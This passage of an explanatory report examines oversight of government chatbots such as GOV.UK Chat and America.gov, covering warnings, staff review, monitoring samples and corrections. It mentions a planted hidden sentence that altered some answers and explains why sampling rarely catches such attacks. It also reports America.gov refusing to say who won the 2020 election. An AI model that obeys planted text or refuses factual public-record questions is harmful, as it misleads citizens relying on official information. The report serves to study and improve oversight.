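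Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising than general ones. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them spot errors in three kinds of task. On GOV.UK Chat, warning users that a tax answer may depend on their other income would probably be more useful than showing a general reminder on every screen.

Few of these studies tested official chatbots. A government logo might make people trust an answer more, but Blanchard and colleagues found little research on the effect of branding. They also point out that advertising can undo a warning. An agency that promotes its chatbot as a reliable way to get official answers gives people a reason to ignore the warning.

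A chatbot's accuracy when tested alone can also be a poor guide to how well people do with it. In a medical study by Bean and colleagues, also covered in the review, AI models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. That was no better than people who used their ordinary resources. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, but part of the gap arose in people's conversations with them, so a more accurate model might not close it.

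### The Air Canada ruling

A warning may not protect the organisation either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, even though another page there gave the correct rule.

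The ruling concerned a small claim against a company, so it does not settle what a government owes someone who loses a benefit because of a chatbot's mistake. But the reasoning fits public services well, because a citizen has no more reason than an airline customer to know that one part of an official website is less reliable than another. The Government Digital Service's record describes GOV.UK Chat as a tool that summarises guidance and makes no decisions, so the record lists no appeals process. A person who misses a deadline because of a wrong summary may have nowhere to complain.

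### Review by staff

Staff cannot realistically approve every answer from a busy chatbot. If a chatbot handled 100,000 of the daily calls to British government helplines and each answer took two minutes to review, the service would need about 440 reviewers a day, and every user would wait at least two minutes instead of 10.7 seconds. Staff approval makes more sense for a small number of questions with serious consequences. For example, the chatbot could pass a question about a benefit appeal to an adviser and answer a question about library opening times itself. The Government Digital Service hopes eventually to connect users to staff in other departments.

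Reviewers also miss errors, as they did with the consultation summaries. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for submitting documents with AI-invented citations, even though checking citations is part of a lawyer's job. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that experts can also struggle to recognise which tasks AI performs poorly. A reviewer who has a few seconds per answer and sees mostly correct ones will probably start approving them by habit. An agency can test for this by occasionally adding a known error to the queue and counting how often reviewers catch it.

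After release, the Government Digital Service uses automatic monitoring to flag possible safety and quality problems for people to review. It also has a separate program, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, to identify unintended responses, but the code is private. Flagged answers help staff find problems, but staff need a random sample to estimate the error rate because the software flags only errors it can recognise. If 2.3% of released answers were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about seven errors, and staff could estimate that the true rate was between about 1% and 5%. Staff should also sample blocked answers to find out how many correct ones the filter removes.

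Sampling is much less likely to catch a rare attack. In the nursery example, the owner's hidden sentence altered about five of 5,000 answers. A random review of 10% of answers would have a 41% chance of including at least one altered answer (1 − 0.9^5), and the reviewer would still have to notice that something was wrong.

### Correcting answers already given

Fixing a page does not help someone who has already acted on the old answer. GOV.UK Chat stores questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, and a code links each user's questions into a conversation history. If a department found that a page had shown the wrong benefit rate for a week, staff could use these records to find every answer that used the page and put a correction in the affected conversations. The transparency record does not describe a process for doing this.

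The correction would have to arrive quickly, since a person with a month to appeal gains nothing from a message sent six weeks later. The agency would also have to delete any cached copies of the wrong answer.

America.gov may find it harder to contact people who received a wrong answer. According to Stan, the president's order forbids the site from creating "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans. This protects privacy, but a service that doesn't record who asked what can only publish a general correction. People who plan to rely on an important answer should save a dated copy.

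TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) recommends that organisations narrow a chatbot's scope or pause its expansion if they cannot tell whether anyone checks its answers or passes serious questions to a person. For a public service, narrowing the scope is usually better, because a chatbot that stops answering questions about appeals can still help people renew a passport.

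### America.gov and the 2020 election

An output rule can also block a correct answer, and outsiders may be unable to tell why. This may have happened when the White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's claim that fraud decided the 2020 election, then began refusing to answer the question while Trump was still speaking at the launch. *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) also found that it had stopped answering that afternoon. The table also includes replies that Lotz and colleagues got the next day. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports further tests by the news agency AFP.

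| Time | Question | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, around the launch | Fraud in the 2020 election | No evidence that widespread fraud changed the outcome | Weissert |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | The 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and criminal convictions | Refused as "political questions" | Weissert |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Who won in 2020 | Refused as "political commentary" | Lotz |
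| 30 September, from a colleague in Arkansas | Who won in 2020 | Biden won | Lotz |
| 30 September | Fraud in the 2020 election | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | No, according to official figures | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Who won in 2020 | Biden won | Lotz |

On the first day, the White House said that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The statement neither confirms nor denies that anyone had changed the rules on political questions. According to the headline on Weissert's article, the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the article gives no evidence of who or what caused the change.

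Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true:

- Someone may have added or tightened a rule against political answers. This would explain why the refusals began so suddenly, but not why some people still got answers the next morning.
- The rule may have been there from the start, with the 2020 election close to the limit of what the models treated as too political. Chance could then decide each reply.
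- Gemini and Grok may have applied the same rule differently.
- The cache may have supplied old replies. With its two-hour limit, this could explain a short overlap after a change, but not one that lasted overnight.
- The wording may have mattered. One of Lotz's colleagues in Florida tried asking who won, and then what federal sources say about who won, as part of a comparison in which different wording sometimes led to different responses.

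Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that chance could be responsible, but that the guardrails could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. The chatbot continued to disagree with Trump about inflation, which is some evidence against a general rule to protect him but is consistent with a narrower rule about elections.

A rule against political commentary is reasonable for a government chatbot, and GOV.UK Chat has a similar one. But the winner of a past election is a matter of official record, and America.gov gave the electoral vote as 306 to 232 when it did answer. A groundedness check would have passed that answer. An accuracy score based only on the answers given would not have counted the refusal as a failure.

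Repeated tests could rule out some of the explanations. If every request had a 50% chance of being refused, 20 independent requests would all be answered about once in a million tries. Getting 20 answers followed by 20 refusals would therefore be strong evidence of a change. The reporters asked far fewer questions, and cached replies would have made their results less independent.

A public record of the rules would settle much of this without testing. It could list each rule in plain language, with examples of questions allowed and blocked under it, the date it took effect, and who approved it and why. Each answer could show which model wrote it, which version of the rules applied, and whether it came from the cache. Lotz could then have checked whether anyone changed the rules during the president's speech.

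Operators have a good reason to keep the exact wording of a guardrail private, because attackers could study it for gaps. That reason does not apply to the subjects a government chatbot refuses to discuss, because users can discover them by asking. GOV.UK Chat's documentation gives examples of these subjects but not the full list or its history, so if the chatbot's answers about an election suddenly changed, outsiders could not check whether the list had changed.
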